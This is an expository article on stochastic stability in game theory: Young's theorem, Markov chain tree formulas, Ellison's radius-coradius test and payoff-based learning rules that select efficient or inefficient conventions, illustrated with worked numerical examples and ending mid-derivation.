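# Stochastic stability and the selection of efficient joint actions by payoff-based learning in games

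## Repeated games, learning from payoffs and long-run behaviour

Stochastic stability, a concept from game theory and the theory of random processes, identifies the states in which a randomly disturbed process spends most of its time in the long run, in the limit as the disturbances become ever rarer. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced it in 1990, and economists and control engineers have since applied it to players who repeat the same game many times and adjust their actions by simple rules. In the most restrictive version, each player sees only its own actions and the resulting payoffs. Young, the engineer Jason Marden and others have designed rules for such players. Under one of these rules, a group spends most of its time at the joint action with the largest total payoff, although no player observes the total.

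### Games, payoffs and welfare

A finite game has a finite set of players, each with a finite set of actions and a payoff function. A joint action consists of one action for each player, chosen in the same round. When the players choose the joint action $a$, player $i$ receives the payoff $U_i(a)$, a number that can depend on every player's action.

The example is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which individual and joint interests conflict. Two players each choose A or B, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

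| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 3/4, 3/4 | 0, 4/5 |
| **Row plays B** | 4/5, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

A pure Nash equilibrium is a joint action at which no player can raise its own payoff by switching action alone. (A,A) is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise its payoff from 3/4 to 4/5 by switching to B. At (B,A) the column player can raise its payoff from 0 to 1/3 by switching to B, and at (A,B) the row player can do the same, so neither is an equilibrium. (B,B) is the only pure Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches to A alone drops from 1/3 to 0.

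The welfare of a joint action is the sum of all players' payoffs there:

$$W(a) = \sum_i U_i(a).$$

Welfare is 1.5 at (A,A), 0.8 at (B,A) and (A,B), and 2/3 at (B,B). A joint action is efficient if it has the largest welfare, so (A,A) is efficient here. The only equilibrium, (B,B), has the lowest welfare in the table.

Efficiency in this sense is stronger than Pareto optimality. A joint action is Pareto optimal if no other joint action gives some player more and no player less. Every efficient joint action is Pareto optimal, because an alternative that gave someone more and nobody less would have a larger sum. But a Pareto optimal joint action need not be efficient. At (B,A) the row player gets 4/5, more than anywhere else in the table, so every alternative makes that player worse off. This makes (B,A) Pareto optimal, although its welfare is barely half that of (A,A). Every joint action in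 the table except (B,B) is Pareto optimal. The literature often blurs the two ideas. For example, Marden, Young and Pao (2011) prove a result about the largest sum, but their title, *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, mentions only the weaker property.

Adding up payoffs makes sense only if they share a scale. In a wind farm they do, because each turbine's payoff is the power it produces and the sum is the power of the farm. A common scale is much harder to justify between people, and the choice of scale can change which joint action is efficient. If we divide the column player's payoffs by 20 and leave the row player's alone, neither player's ranking of the outcomes changes, so (B,B) is still the only equilibrium and the same three joint actions are still Pareto optimal. But the welfare of (A,A) is now 0.7875 and that of (B,A) is 0.8, so (B,A) becomes efficient.

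Papers in this field usually assume that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, make this assumption "without loss of generality". The claim holds if one divides everyone's payoffs by the same number. It also holds if one adds a constant to one player's payoffs, because this raises the welfare of every joint action equally. However, rescaling each player's payoffs separately to fill the interval can change which joint action is efficient.

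### What a player can observe

The players now repeat the game in rounds $t = 1, 2, 3, \dots$. In each round they choose actions simultaneously and then receive their payoffs. A learning rule turns what a player has observed so far into a probability for each of its actions in the coming round. We write $p_i(t)$ for player $i$'s probabilities in round $t$.

An uncoupled rule uses the past actions of all players and the player's own payoff function, but not the payoff functions of the others:

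$$p_i(t) = F_i\big(a(1), \dots, a(t-1);\, U_i\big).$$

A payoff-based rule, also called completely uncoupled, uses only the player's own past actions and the payoffs they brought:

$$p_i(t) = F_i\big(a_i(1), U_i(a(1)),\, \dots,\, a_i(t-1), U_i(a(t-1))\big).$$

In *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, Talebi (2013) describes the game as a black box to a player with a payoff-based rule. The player chooses an action and receives a payoff, but does not know its own payoff function or even how many other players there are.

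The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the difference. Suppose both players have been playing A. Under an uncoupled rule, the row player sees that the column player chose A and uses its own payoff function to work out that B would have given it 4/5. Under a payoff-based rule, the row player knows only that A has been giving it 3/4. It has to play B to learn B's payoff, and what it learns holds only while the column player keeps playing A. If the column player switches to B, the row player's payoff from A falls to 0, and the row player cannot tell why from what it observes.

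In engineered systems, agents often have little to learn from except their own payoffs. Li and Marden, in *Designing Games for Distributed Optimization*, describe the designer's ideal as a control rule for each agent that needs as little information as possible. Wind farms are the usual example. Each turbine slows the wind that reaches the turbines behind it, so the setting that is best for one turbine can reduce the farm's total power. Marden and colleagues consider turbines that have no communication system for sharing their settings, and add that engineers do not understand the aerodynamics well enough to calculate the farm's output from those settings.

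Without the model, the engineer also can't use a popular alternative design, which sets each turbine's payoff to its marginal contribution, the farm's total output with the turbine running minus the total without it. With these payoffs, the joint action with the largest total power also maximises a single function that tracks every player's incentives. Calculating the marginal contributions requires the missing model, whereas a turbine can always measure its own power. Shah and Marden list vehicles in a traffic network and arrays of sensors as further systems of interconnected parts.

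Social scientists study payoff-based learning for a different reason, its realism. *Learning by Trial and Error* (Young, 2008) gives the example of commuters choosing routes to work. Their choices determine the congestion, but no commuter knows the others' routes or how those routes affect the length of the trip. Firms seldom know their competitors' pricing and marketing strategies precisely, and traders in a financial market may not know who the other traders are.

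Experiments give this picture some support. In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) had 18 subjects in each session choose repeatedly between a main road and a side road with less capacity. In one treatment subjects learned only their own travel time, and in another they learned the times on both roads. The average numbers on the two roads came close to an equilibrium, but the numbers kept fluctuating until the end of the sessions. In the abstract of a talk, also called *Learning by trial and error*, Young reports that laboratory subjects who had no information about the game and could not see others' actions showed the basic features of trial-and-error rules. Young does not offer the specific rule in the 2008 paper as an empirical model of how people learn.

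In the economic theory of repeated games, threats can sustain cooperation. For example, each player plays A as long as the other does, and answers B with B. The folk theorem gives conditions under which patient players can sustain an efficient joint action in this way. Marden and colleagues point out that most equilibria of this kind require players to condition their behaviour on what they have seen others do. Payoff-based learners cannot do that. They also do not plan ahead, and only apply their rule to the payoffs they receive.

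Theory, like the behaviour of Selten's commuters, suggests that a group of learners may never settle completely. Young cites a result by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell about deterministic uncoupled rules that depend only on how often players have chosen each action. For a large class of games, no such rule makes play converge to a Nash equilibrium round by round. Young therefore requires only that the players be at an equilibrium in a large share of rounds. The rules that achieve this contain some randomness, and analysing them requires Markov chains.

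### Markov chains and the role of noise

A Markov chain moves among states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. If every player uses a rule with finite memory, the group as a whole forms such a chain. Its state must include everything the rules use. In the rules of Young and Marden, the state includes, for each player, the action the player currently treats as normal, the payoff it expects from that action, and a variable that governs whether it searches for another action.

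Two states are enough to show the main ideas. Let the chain be in state X when both players play A and in state Y when both play B, and ignore the mixed cases. In each round the chain moves from X to Y with probability $p$ and from Y to X with probability $q$. If $x_t$ is the probability of finding it in X in round $t$, then

$$x_{t+1} = (1-p)\,x_t + q\,(1-x_t).$$

A stationary distribution is an assignment of probabilities to the states that a further round leaves unchanged. Setting $x_{t+1} = x_t$ gives

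$$x^* = \frac{q}{p+q}.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.3$, for example, the chain spends three quarters of its rounds in X over the long run. Subtracting $x^*$ from both sides of the equation for $x_{t+1}$ shows what happens to the influence of the starting point:

$$x_{t+1} - x^* = (1-p-q)\,(x_t - x^*).$$

With the same numbers, the distance from the stationary value is multiplied by 0.6 each round. After ten rounds less than one per cent of it remains, so the chain's starting point makes almost no difference.

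This changes when the chain can get stuck. A recurrence class is a set of states that the chain never leaves once it enters, and within which it keeps returning to every state. If $p$ and $q$ are both positive, X and Y together form one recurrence class. If $p$ is zero and $q$ is positive, X is a recurrence class by itself, and the chain eventually leaves Y for good. If both are zero, X and Y are separate recurrence classes. The factor $1-p-q$ is then 1, so the distance never shrinks and every value of $x$ is stationary. A group that starts at (A,A) or (B,B) stays there, so we cannot predict its long-run behaviour without knowing where it started.

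The textbook chapter *Analysis of these models* contains a larger example, with a hundred agents. When two agents meet, they get 1 each if both choose the first action, 2 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. From time to time one agent looks at another and copies its action if the other did better. Eventually all hundred choose the same action, and nobody changes after that because there is no other action to copy. Which action they end up with is random, and the odds depend on how many agents chose each action at the start.

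A little noise removes this dependence. If agents occasionally pick an action at random, the chain can get from any state to any other, and it can stay in the same state for two rounds in a row. These two properties guarantee that the chain has exactly one stationary distribution, that it approaches this distribution from every starting point, and that the probability of each state equals the long-run share of time the chain spends there.

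Noise does more than erase the past, because the stationary distribution can be very lopsided. Go back to the two-state chain and let $\varepsilon$ be a small positive number, the noise level. Suppose that leaving Y takes one unlikely event, so that $q = \varepsilon$, while leaving X takes two at once, so that $p = \varepsilon^2$. The share of time in X is then

$$x^* = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

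At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this share is 99 per cent, and it approaches 1 as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Without noise, the process would stay forever in whichever of X and Y it started in. If both moves had probability $\varepsilon$, the process would spend half its time in each state, however small the noise. The outcome depends on how the two escape probabilities compare as they go to zero. Young's theory compares them using resistance, which is the power of $\varepsilon$ in the probability of a move.

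A state is stochastically stable if its share of time in the stationary distribution does not go to zero as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. In the second-to-last example, X is stochastically stable and Y is not, but when both moves have probability $\varepsilon$, both states are stochastically stable. Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret (2025) explain in *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* that a small enough $\varepsilon$ brings the share of time the process spends in the stochastically stable states, taken together, as close to 1 as desired. The noise level stays fixed while the game runs, and players continue to make rare departures indefinitely.

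The definition takes time to infinity before shrinking the noise, so it does not guarantee anything about the first thousand rounds, or even the first million. In the two-state chain with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a group that starts in Y takes 100 rounds on average to leave; with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it takes 1,000. Larger systems can be far slower. *Analysis of these models* follows 30 imitating agents with a noise level of $10^{-10}$ in a game whose only stochastically stable state is the one where all of them play the same aggressive action. The population stays near an even split until roughly the ten-millionth revision, and the stationary distribution does not describe it well until about the ten-billionth.

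### Can the efficient joint action be the stable one?

For a given learning rule, one can ask which joint action the players choose most of the time when the noise is small, and whether it can be the efficient one. In the prisoner's dilemma, either player gains 1/20 by unilaterally leaving (A,A), and neither gains by unilaterally leaving (B,B). If players adopt every improvement they happen to find, they will drift from (A,A) towards (B,B) and return only by coincidence.

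Marden and colleagues nevertheless proved that a payoff-based rule can make the efficient joint actions the only stochastically stable ones, whether or not they are equilibria. Their theorem covers every game in which each group of players can affect the payoff of someone outside it, including this prisoner's dilemma. It also requires every player to follow the rule. Shah and Marden showed that the result can fail if just one player always repeats the same action or picks actions at random. Understanding how a rule can keep two players at (A,A) when each would gain by leaving requires comparing escape probabilities in chains with many more than two states.

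## How small errors determine the long-run state

In a chain with two states, the probabilities of leaving each state determine where the chain spends its time. With three or more states, these probabilities are not enough to determine this. The chain can spend most of its time in a state it leaves often, because it nearly always comes straight back, and little time in a state it rarely leaves, because it almost never gets there. Young's theorem accounts for all these routes by ranking states according to how much unlikely behaviour it takes to reach them from everywhere else.

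### Origins

The mathematics comes from the study of continuous systems under small random disturbances. Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell approximated such systems by Markov chains. Pitman and Tang (2016) recount in *Tree formulas, mean first passage times and Kemeny's constant* that Freidlin and Wentzell proved a formula for stationary distributions as an auxiliary lemma in this work. Betz and Le Roux (2015), in *Stable states of perturbed Markov chains*, trace the general question back further, to work by Eyring and Kramers on chemical reactions.

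Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, applied these methods to evolution in games. The standard concept there was the evolutionarily stable strategy, which a small group of mutants cannot displace once the whole population uses it. This concept deals with a single small invasion, and Foster and Young observed that it does not capture long-run stability when random shocks keep coming, because the shocks can accumulate. Their concept, stochastic stability, also differs from an attractor, which is a set of states towards which an undisturbed system moves. In the two-state chain with escape probabilities $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^2$, the undisturbed chain stays forever in whichever state it starts in, X or Y, but only X is stochastically stable.

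In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) models people who repeatedly play a coordination game, in which players do well by matching each other's actions. They choose the best reply to incomplete information about past play, but occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, they typically play one equilibrium almost all the time. To identify that equilibrium, Young proved a general theorem about perturbed Markov processes, which researchers have since applied far beyond coordination games.

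### Regular perturbed Markov processes

Let $P^0$ be the transition matrix of the chain without noise, and $P^\varepsilon$ the matrix at noise level $\varepsilon$. The entry $P^\varepsilon_{zz'}$ is the probability of moving from state $z$ to state $z'$ in one round. The number of states is finite. The family of chains is a regular perturbed Markov process if it meets three conditions:

1. For every sufficiently small $\varepsilon > 0$, the chain can get from any state to any other, and it does not run in a cycle of fixed length.
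2. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, every entry of $P^\varepsilon$ approaches the corresponding entry of $P^0$.
3. For every transition that noise makes possible, there is a number $r(z \to z') \ge 0$ such that

$$0 < \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{P^\varepsilon_{zz'}}{\varepsilon^{\,r(z \to z')}} < \infty.$$

The number $r(z \to z')$ is the resistance of the transition. It is zero exactly when the transition can happen without noise. A transition that needs one mistake of probability $\varepsilon$ has resistance 1, and one that needs two such independent mistakes in the same round has resistance 2 because their probabilities multiply. Resistances need not be whole numbers, since a learning rule can make some departures rarer than others by giving them a probability such as $\varepsilon^{1.7}$.

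Without the third condition, there may be no stochastically stable state. Betz and Le Roux give an example with two states, $x$ and $y$. The chain leaves $x$ with probability $\varepsilon^2$ and leaves $y$ with probability $\varepsilon^{2+\cos(1/\varepsilon)}$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the second exponent keeps oscillating between 1 and 3. When it is near 3, the chain is much less likely to leave $y$ than $x$, so it spends nearly all its time in $y$, and when it is near 1, the chain spends nearly all its time in $x$. The oscillation never dies down, so neither state's share of the time stays bounded away from zero. Betz and Le Roux also show that the transition probabilities don't have to behave like powers of $\varepsilon$. It is enough that, for any two products of transition probabilities, one is at most a constant times the other when $\varepsilon$ is small. Learning rules with fixed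 exponents always satisfy this condition.

### Young's theorem

The resistance of a path is the sum of the resistances of its steps, because the probability of following a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For two recurrence classes $E$ and $F$ of the chain without noise, let $r(E \to F)$ be the smallest resistance of any path from $E$ to $F$. Finding it is a shortest-path problem. Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, uses Dijkstra's algorithm for a closely related purpose, taking the negative logarithm of each transition probability as the length of a step.

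A tree rooted at a recurrence class has one arrow out of every other class, and following the arrows always leads to the root. With $M$ classes, the tree has $M-1$ arrows, and its resistance is the sum of the arrows' resistances. The stochastic potential of a class $E$, written $\gamma(E)$, is the smallest resistance of any tree rooted at $E$.

By Young's theorem, the stationary distribution $\mu^\varepsilon$ approaches a limit $\mu^0$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. This limit is one of the stationary distributions of the chain without noise, and a state has positive probability in it if and only if the state belongs to a recurrence class with the smallest stochastic potential.

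Without noise, the chain may have many stationary distributions, and the theorem selects one of them. Researchers still apply it in much the same way three decades later. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025), for example, shows that a learning process meets the theorem's conditions, finds the recurrence classes, and then compares their potentials. Comparing potentials is usually the hardest step because it requires finding a minimum over trees.

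### Nine trees in a chain with three states

Consider three states in which the chain stays put unless something unlikely happens. It moves from state $i$ to state $j$ with probability $\varepsilon^{r_{ij}}$, where the resistances are:

| | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **from 1** | – | 1 | 4 |
| **from 2** | 3 | – | 3 |
| **from 3** | 2 | 3 | – |

The process stays in its current state with the remaining probability. At $\varepsilon = 0$ it never moves, so each state is a recurrence class by itself. No indirect route has lower total resistance than the direct step. For example, the direct step from state 3 to state 2 has resistance 3, and so does the route through state 1.

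A tree with root 1 has one arrow out of 2 and one out of 3, and three such pairs lead to 1. Roots 2 and 3 also have three trees each, which makes nine in total.

| Root | Arrows | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2→1, 3→1 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| 1 | 2→1, 3→2 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 1 | 2→3, 3→1 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| 2 | 1→2, 3→2 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| 2 | 1→2, 3→1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 2 | 1→3, 3→2 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| 3 | 1→3, 2→3 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
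| 3 | 1→3, 2→1 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| 3 | 1→2, 2→3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

The potentials are therefore $\gamma(1) = 5$, $\gamma(2) = 3$ and $\gamma(3) = 4$, and state 2 is the only stochastically stable state.

One could have found the lowest-resistance tree without listing them all. A tree with root 2 must contain an exit from state 1 and an exit from state 3. The lowest-resistance exits from these states have resistances 1 and 2, so the tree's total resistance is at least 3, and these two exits do form a tree. A tree with any other root must contain an exit from state 2, which has resistance 3, and an exit from one more state, so its total is greater than 3. Proofs about learning rules often use the same kind of lower bound.

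A tree does not describe a path that the chain takes. The arrows 3→1 and 1→2 happen to form a route from state 3 to state 2, but the arrows in the tree 1→2, 3→2 do not form a single route. Both trees count towards the weight of state 2 because of an exact formula for the stationary distribution.

### The tree theorem and the proof

The Markov chain tree theorem holds for any finite chain that can get from every state to every other. For each state $z$, take all trees on the full set of states with $z$ as the root. Multiply the transition probabilities along the arrows of each tree, and add up these products:

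$$w(z) = \sum_{T \text{ with root } z} \;\; \prod_{(x \to y) \in T} P_{xy}.$$

The stationary probability of $z$ is then its part of the total weight:

$$\mu(z) = \frac{w(z)}{\sum_{y} w(y)}.$$

Pitman and Tang repeat a three-sentence proof by Freidlin and Wentzell, which is expanded here. Fix a state $z$ and consider every diagram in which each state has exactly one outgoing arrow and there is exactly one cycle, which passes through $z$. An arrow from $z$ back to itself counts as a cycle. The weight of a diagram is the product of the probabilities on its arrows. There are two ways to add up the weights of all these diagrams.

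Removing the arrow out of $z$ leaves a tree with root $z$. Conversely, adding any arrow $z \to y$ to such a tree creates exactly one cycle through $z$. The total weight is therefore $w(z) \sum_y P_{zy}$, which equals $w(z)$ because the probabilities $P_{zy}$ sum to 1.

Alternatively, remove the arrow by which the cycle enters $z$. If it comes from $x$, what remains is a tree with root $x$. Adding up over all possible $x$ gives the total weight $\sum_x w(x) P_{xz}$. Since both sums cover the same diagrams,

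$$\sum_x w(x)\,P_{xz} = w(z) \quad \text{for every state } z.$$

By this equation, one more round leaves the weights unchanged, so they are proportional to the stationary distribution. The argument does not assume that the chain is aperiodic, and *Various proofs of the Fundamental Theorem of Markov Chains* (2022) notes the same about another proof, which exchanges arrows between trees. Aperiodicity matters for whether the chain converges to the distribution from every starting point.

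The rest of Young's theorem follows from comparing powers of $\varepsilon$. In a regular perturbed process, an arrow with resistance $r$ contributes a factor of order $\varepsilon^r$ to a tree's product, so the whole product is of order $\varepsilon$ to the resistance of the tree. The terms of $w(z)$ are all positive, so they cannot cancel, and those with the lowest power dominate when $\varepsilon$ is small. Hence $w(z)$ is of order $\varepsilon^{\gamma(z)}$, where $\gamma(z)$ is now the smallest resistance of a tree on all states with root $z$. Dividing $w(z)$ by the total weight gives the stationary probability of $z$, which has a positive limit for the states with the smallest $\gamma$ and tends to zero for all others. Letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero in the equation for a stationary distribution then shows that the limiting distribution is stationary for the chain without noise.

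In the three-state chain, the nine trees give

$$w(1) = 2\varepsilon^5 + \varepsilon^6, \qquad w(2) = \varepsilon^3 + \varepsilon^4 + \varepsilon^7, \qquad w(3) = \varepsilon^4 + 2\varepsilon^7.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the weights of states 1, 2 and 3 are about $2.01 \times 10^{-10}$, $1.01 \times 10^{-6}$ and $1.00 \times 10^{-8}$. State 2 has a 0.990 share of the total weight, state 3 has 0.0098, and state 1 has 0.0002.

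### Why trees on recurrence classes are enough

The tree theorem uses trees on all states, and so does one version of Young's result. In the form given in *Stochastic Stability in Schelling's Segregation Model with Markovian Asynchronous Update* (2018), the stochastically stable states are the roots of the trees with the least resistance among all rooted trees. This version is unwieldy for learning rules. Under the rule of Marden and colleagues, each player in the prisoner's dilemma has one of two moods, one of two actions and one of four payoffs. This gives 16 states per player and 256 for the pair, but only five recurrence classes. Pitman and Tang note that $n$ states allow up to $n^{n-2}$ trees for each root, which is 125 for $n = 5$ and a number with more than 600 digits for $n = 256$. Fast algorithms can find a tree with the least resistance without listing them all, and according to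 Betz and Le Roux the time to find all stable states grows only with the cube of the number of states, but having just five classes still makes a proof easier to write.

Trees on the recurrence classes give the same answer as trees on all states because movement without noise has zero resistance. Without noise, the chain eventually enters a recurrence class from any state outside them, and it can move from any state in a class to any other in that class. Any tree on the classes therefore extends to a tree on all states without adding resistance. To construct the larger tree, we replace each arrow with a path of least total resistance and give each remaining state a zero-resistance step along a route to one of the classes, or within its own class. Where paths overlap, we keep only one arrow out of each state, which cannot increase the total resistance.

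It is less obvious that a tree on all states cannot have lower total resistance. Two branches from different classes can meet at a state $y$ outside the classes and share the rest of the route. The large tree then counts the resistance of the shared stretch once, while separate arrows between classes seem to count it twice. We can avoid the double counting by rerouting the branches. From $y$, the chain without noise can reach some class $E$ with zero resistance. If the route from $E$ to the root does not pass through $y$, we can redirect all the branches from $y$ to $E$ and drop the old stretch. If it does pass through $y$, we can keep the branch that contains $E$ on the old stretch and redirect the others from $y$ to $E$, so the stretch is still counted only once. Repeating this wherever branches meet produces a tree on the classes whose total resistance is no greater than the original's.

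Moving the root from one state to another within a recurrent class adds no resistance, so all states in the class have the same stochastic potential. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, describes stochastic stability as a property of classes, since if one state in a class is stochastically stable, all of them are. A state outside the recurrent classes is never stochastically stable, because the chain without noise eventually leaves it for good and every stationary distribution of that chain gives it zero probability.

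### Comparing the shares of two states

The proof also shows how quickly the unstable states lose their share. Dividing one weight by another gives, for small $\varepsilon$,

$$\frac{\mu^\varepsilon(z)}{\mu^\varepsilon(z')} \approx C\, \varepsilon^{\,\gamma(z) - \gamma(z')},$$

where the constant $C$ depends on how many cheapest trees each state has and on the constants in front of the powers of $\varepsilon$. In the example, the potentials of states 3 and 2 differ by 1, and the ratio of their shares at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is 0.0099. The potentials of states 1 and 2 differ by 2. Because two trees with root 1 tie at a resistance of 5, the ratio is close to $2\varepsilon^2$, or 0.0002.

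Blume gets such ratios without trees, by observing the chain only when it is in one of two states. These observations form a two-state chain, whose long-run shares depend only on the probabilities of crossing from each state to the other before returning. Starting from state 2, the chain reaches 3 before returning with a probability of about $\varepsilon^3$. Starting from 3, it reaches 2 before returning with a probability of about $\varepsilon^2$, mostly by way of state 1. The ratio of the first probability to the second is about $\varepsilon$, which matches the result from trees. Crossing probabilities are easy to work out in small chains but laborious when there are many detours.

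Changing the resistances can change which state is stable. If the resistance from 1 to 2 rises from 1 to 4, the potentials become 5, 6 and 7, and state 1 is stable instead of state 2. Critics have objected to the whole approach on these grounds. Norman reports Bergin and Lipman's result that if the probability of a mistake may depend on the current state, a suitable choice of probabilities can select any strict Nash equilibrium, meaning one at which every player would lose by switching alone. This is a serious problem for economists who want to predict behaviour, because the prediction depends on details of people's mistakes that are hard to observe. It is less of a problem for engineers, who choose the exponents when they design a learning rule.

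### What stability does not guarantee

The theorem establishes only that a state is stochastically stable, not that the chain spends most of its time there at the noise level in use, or that it will get there soon.

Potentials depend on powers of $\varepsilon$, not on the constants in front of them, but at a fixed noise level the constants can determine which state is most likely. Suppose both exits from state 3 become a thousand times less likely, with probabilities $\varepsilon^2/1000$ and $\varepsilon^3/1000$. The resistances are unchanged, so state 2 is still the only stochastically stable state. But every tree with root 1 or 2 contains an exit from state 3, and no tree with root 3 does, so the change multiplies the weight of state 3 by a thousand relative to the others. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the chain spends 91 per cent of its time in state 3 and 9 per cent in state 2. State 2 becomes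 the most likely state once $\varepsilon$ falls below about 0.001. Azomahou and Opolot (2014), in *Epsilon-stability and the speed of learning in network games*, call an outcome epsilon-stable at a given noise level if it has the largest probability in the stationary distribution at that level.

Even a state with nearly all of the long-run share may take a long time to reach. The trees give exact waiting times too. To find the average time from $i$ to $j$, Pitman and Tang take all the trees with root $j$ and leave out one factor from each product, the probability of the last step on the path from $i$ to $j$. They then divide the sum of these shortened products by $w(j)$. For the journey from state 3 to state 2 in the original example, this gives

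$$m_{32} = \frac{P_{12} + P_{31} + P_{13}}{P_{12}P_{32} + P_{12}P_{31} + P_{13}P_{32}} = \frac{\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon^4}{\varepsilon^3 + \varepsilon^4 + \varepsilon^7} \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

| Noise level | Long-run share of state 2 | Average rounds from state 3 to state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.901 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 1,000,000 |

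Reducing the noise by a factor of ten cuts the time spent in other states about tenfold, but it makes the journey a hundred times longer. The journey also depends on the starting point, and from state 1 it takes only about 100 rounds on average at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A group that starts in state 3 and plays for 5,000 rounds will probably never reach the stable state, however large that state's long-run share. According to Norman, critics objected soon after the first papers that the results needed vanishing noise, which meant unacceptably long waits.

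### Ellison's radius and coradius

*Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability…* (Ellison, 2000) gives a test that identifies stochastically stable states and puts an upper bound on the expected time to reach them. The test compares how hard a set of states is to leave with how hard it is to reach.

Let $\Omega$ be a recurrence class, or several taken together. Its basin of attraction consists of the states from which the chain without noise is certain to end up in $\Omega$. The radius $R(\Omega)$ is the smallest resistance of any path out of that basin. For the coradius $CR(\Omega)$, find the cheapest path to $\Omega$ from each state outside it, and take the resistance of the most expensive of these. If

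$$R(\Omega) > CR(\Omega),$$

then $\Omega$ contains all the stochastically stable states.

For a single class, this follows from replacing one arrow in a tree. Any tree rooted at another class $F$ contains an arrow out of $\Omega$, which has resistance at least $R(\Omega)$. Replacing that arrow with one from $F$ to $\Omega$, which has resistance at most $CR(\Omega)$, gives a tree rooted at $\Omega$. When $R(\Omega) > CR(\Omega)$, the new tree has lower total resistance than the old one, so no other class can have the smallest potential.

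This test is too weak to decide the three-state example. State 2 has a radius of 3, because both of its exits have resistance 3. Its coradius is also 3, because both paths to it from state 3, the direct one and the one through state 1, have a total resistance of 3.

The coradius overstates the difficulty of the route through state 1. The chain takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to get from 3 to 1, then stays in 1 until another unlikely event carries it to 2, after about $1/\varepsilon$ more rounds. Together, the two waits come to about 10,000 rounds at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The total resistance of $2 + 1 = 3$ implies a wait of about $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds, or a million, which would be right if both unlikely events had to happen in quick succession. Ellison argues that evolution is faster when it can proceed in small steps, resting in intermediate states along the way.

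The modified coradius allows for this. From the resistance of each path it subtracts the radii of the recurrence classes $L_j$ that the path passes through on its way:

$$CR^*(\Omega) = \max_{z \notin \Omega}\; \min_{\text{paths from } z \text{ to } \Omega} \Big[\, r(\text{path}) - \sum_j R(L_j) \Big].$$

State 1 has a radius of 1, so the route from state 3 through state 1 to state 2 now counts as $3 - 1 = 2$. The route from state 1 to state 2 counts as 1. The larger value is 2, so $CR^*(2) = 2$. This is less than state 2's radius of 3, so state 2 is stable by the modified test.

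In Norman's statement of the theorem, $R(\Omega) > CR^*(\Omega)$ implies that $\Omega$ contains every stable state and that the expected wait to reach it, from any starting point, is at most of order $\varepsilon^{-CR^*(\Omega)}$. The first part holds because each stay in $\Omega$ and its basin lasts on the order of $\varepsilon^{-R}$ rounds, while each absence lasts at most on the order of $\varepsilon^{-CR^*}$, so the share of time away is at most of order $\varepsilon^{R - CR^*}$, which goes to zero. With $R = 3$ and $CR^* = 2$, this gives a wait of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ and a share of order $\varepsilon$ for the other states, in line with the exact figures.

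The test is sufficient but not necessary, and it can fail to give an answer where Young's theorem does. If the move from state 2 to state 3 in the example instead has resistance 5, and both moves out of state 3 have resistance 4, the radius of state 2 is still 3 but its modified coradius becomes 4, so the test is inconclusive. The radius measures how easily the chain can leave state 2, regardless of where it goes. Here the lowest-resistance exit leads only to state 1, from which the chain nearly always goes straight back. Young's tree calculation accounts for that return and gives states 1, 2 and 3 potentials of 7, 5 and 6, so state 2 is still the only stochastically stable state.

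## Why small errors often select an inefficient convention

When a group has two conventions to choose from, Young's theorem reduces to comparing the number of mistakes needed to move from the first convention to the second with the number needed to move back. This comparison need not favour the convention with the larger total payoff. A population of twelve players is enough to show this.

### Twelve players and two conventions

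In this coordination game, players do better by matching on A than on B:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays B** | 3, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both (A,A) and (B,B) are strict equilibria, because a player who deviates alone drops from 5 to 3 at (A,A) and from 4 to 0 at (B,B). Welfare is 10 at (A,A) and 8 at (B,B), so (A,A) is efficient.

Suppose a share $x$ of a population plays A and players meet at random. A then earns $5x$ on average and B earns $3x + 4(1-x)$, so A is the better reply only if $x$ exceeds 2/3.

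*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) analysed finite populations in which successful actions spread while random mutations keep disturbing the process. In a simple version of the model, one randomly chosen player revises its action in each round. It picks the best reply to the current shares of the two actions with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the other action with probability $\varepsilon$. If the two are equally good, it picks each with probability $1/2$. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the same for every player and in every state.

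If all twelve players start at A, three mistakes leave nine playing A, which is more than two thirds, so later revisions tend to bring the others back. A fourth mistake leaves eight playing A, which makes the two actions equally good, and the population can then drift to B without any further mistake. In the other direction, eight players must switch to A by mistake before A becomes as good as B. Each mistake has resistance 1, and with two recurrence classes every tree has a single arrow, so the stochastic potential is 4 for the state where all play B and 8 for the state where all play A. Therefore only B, the less efficient convention, is stochastically stable.

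This chain is simple enough to solve exactly. The share of time with everyone at A, divided by the share with everyone at B, is

$$\frac{\mu^\varepsilon(\text{all A})}{\mu^\varepsilon(\text{all B})} = \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^4,$$

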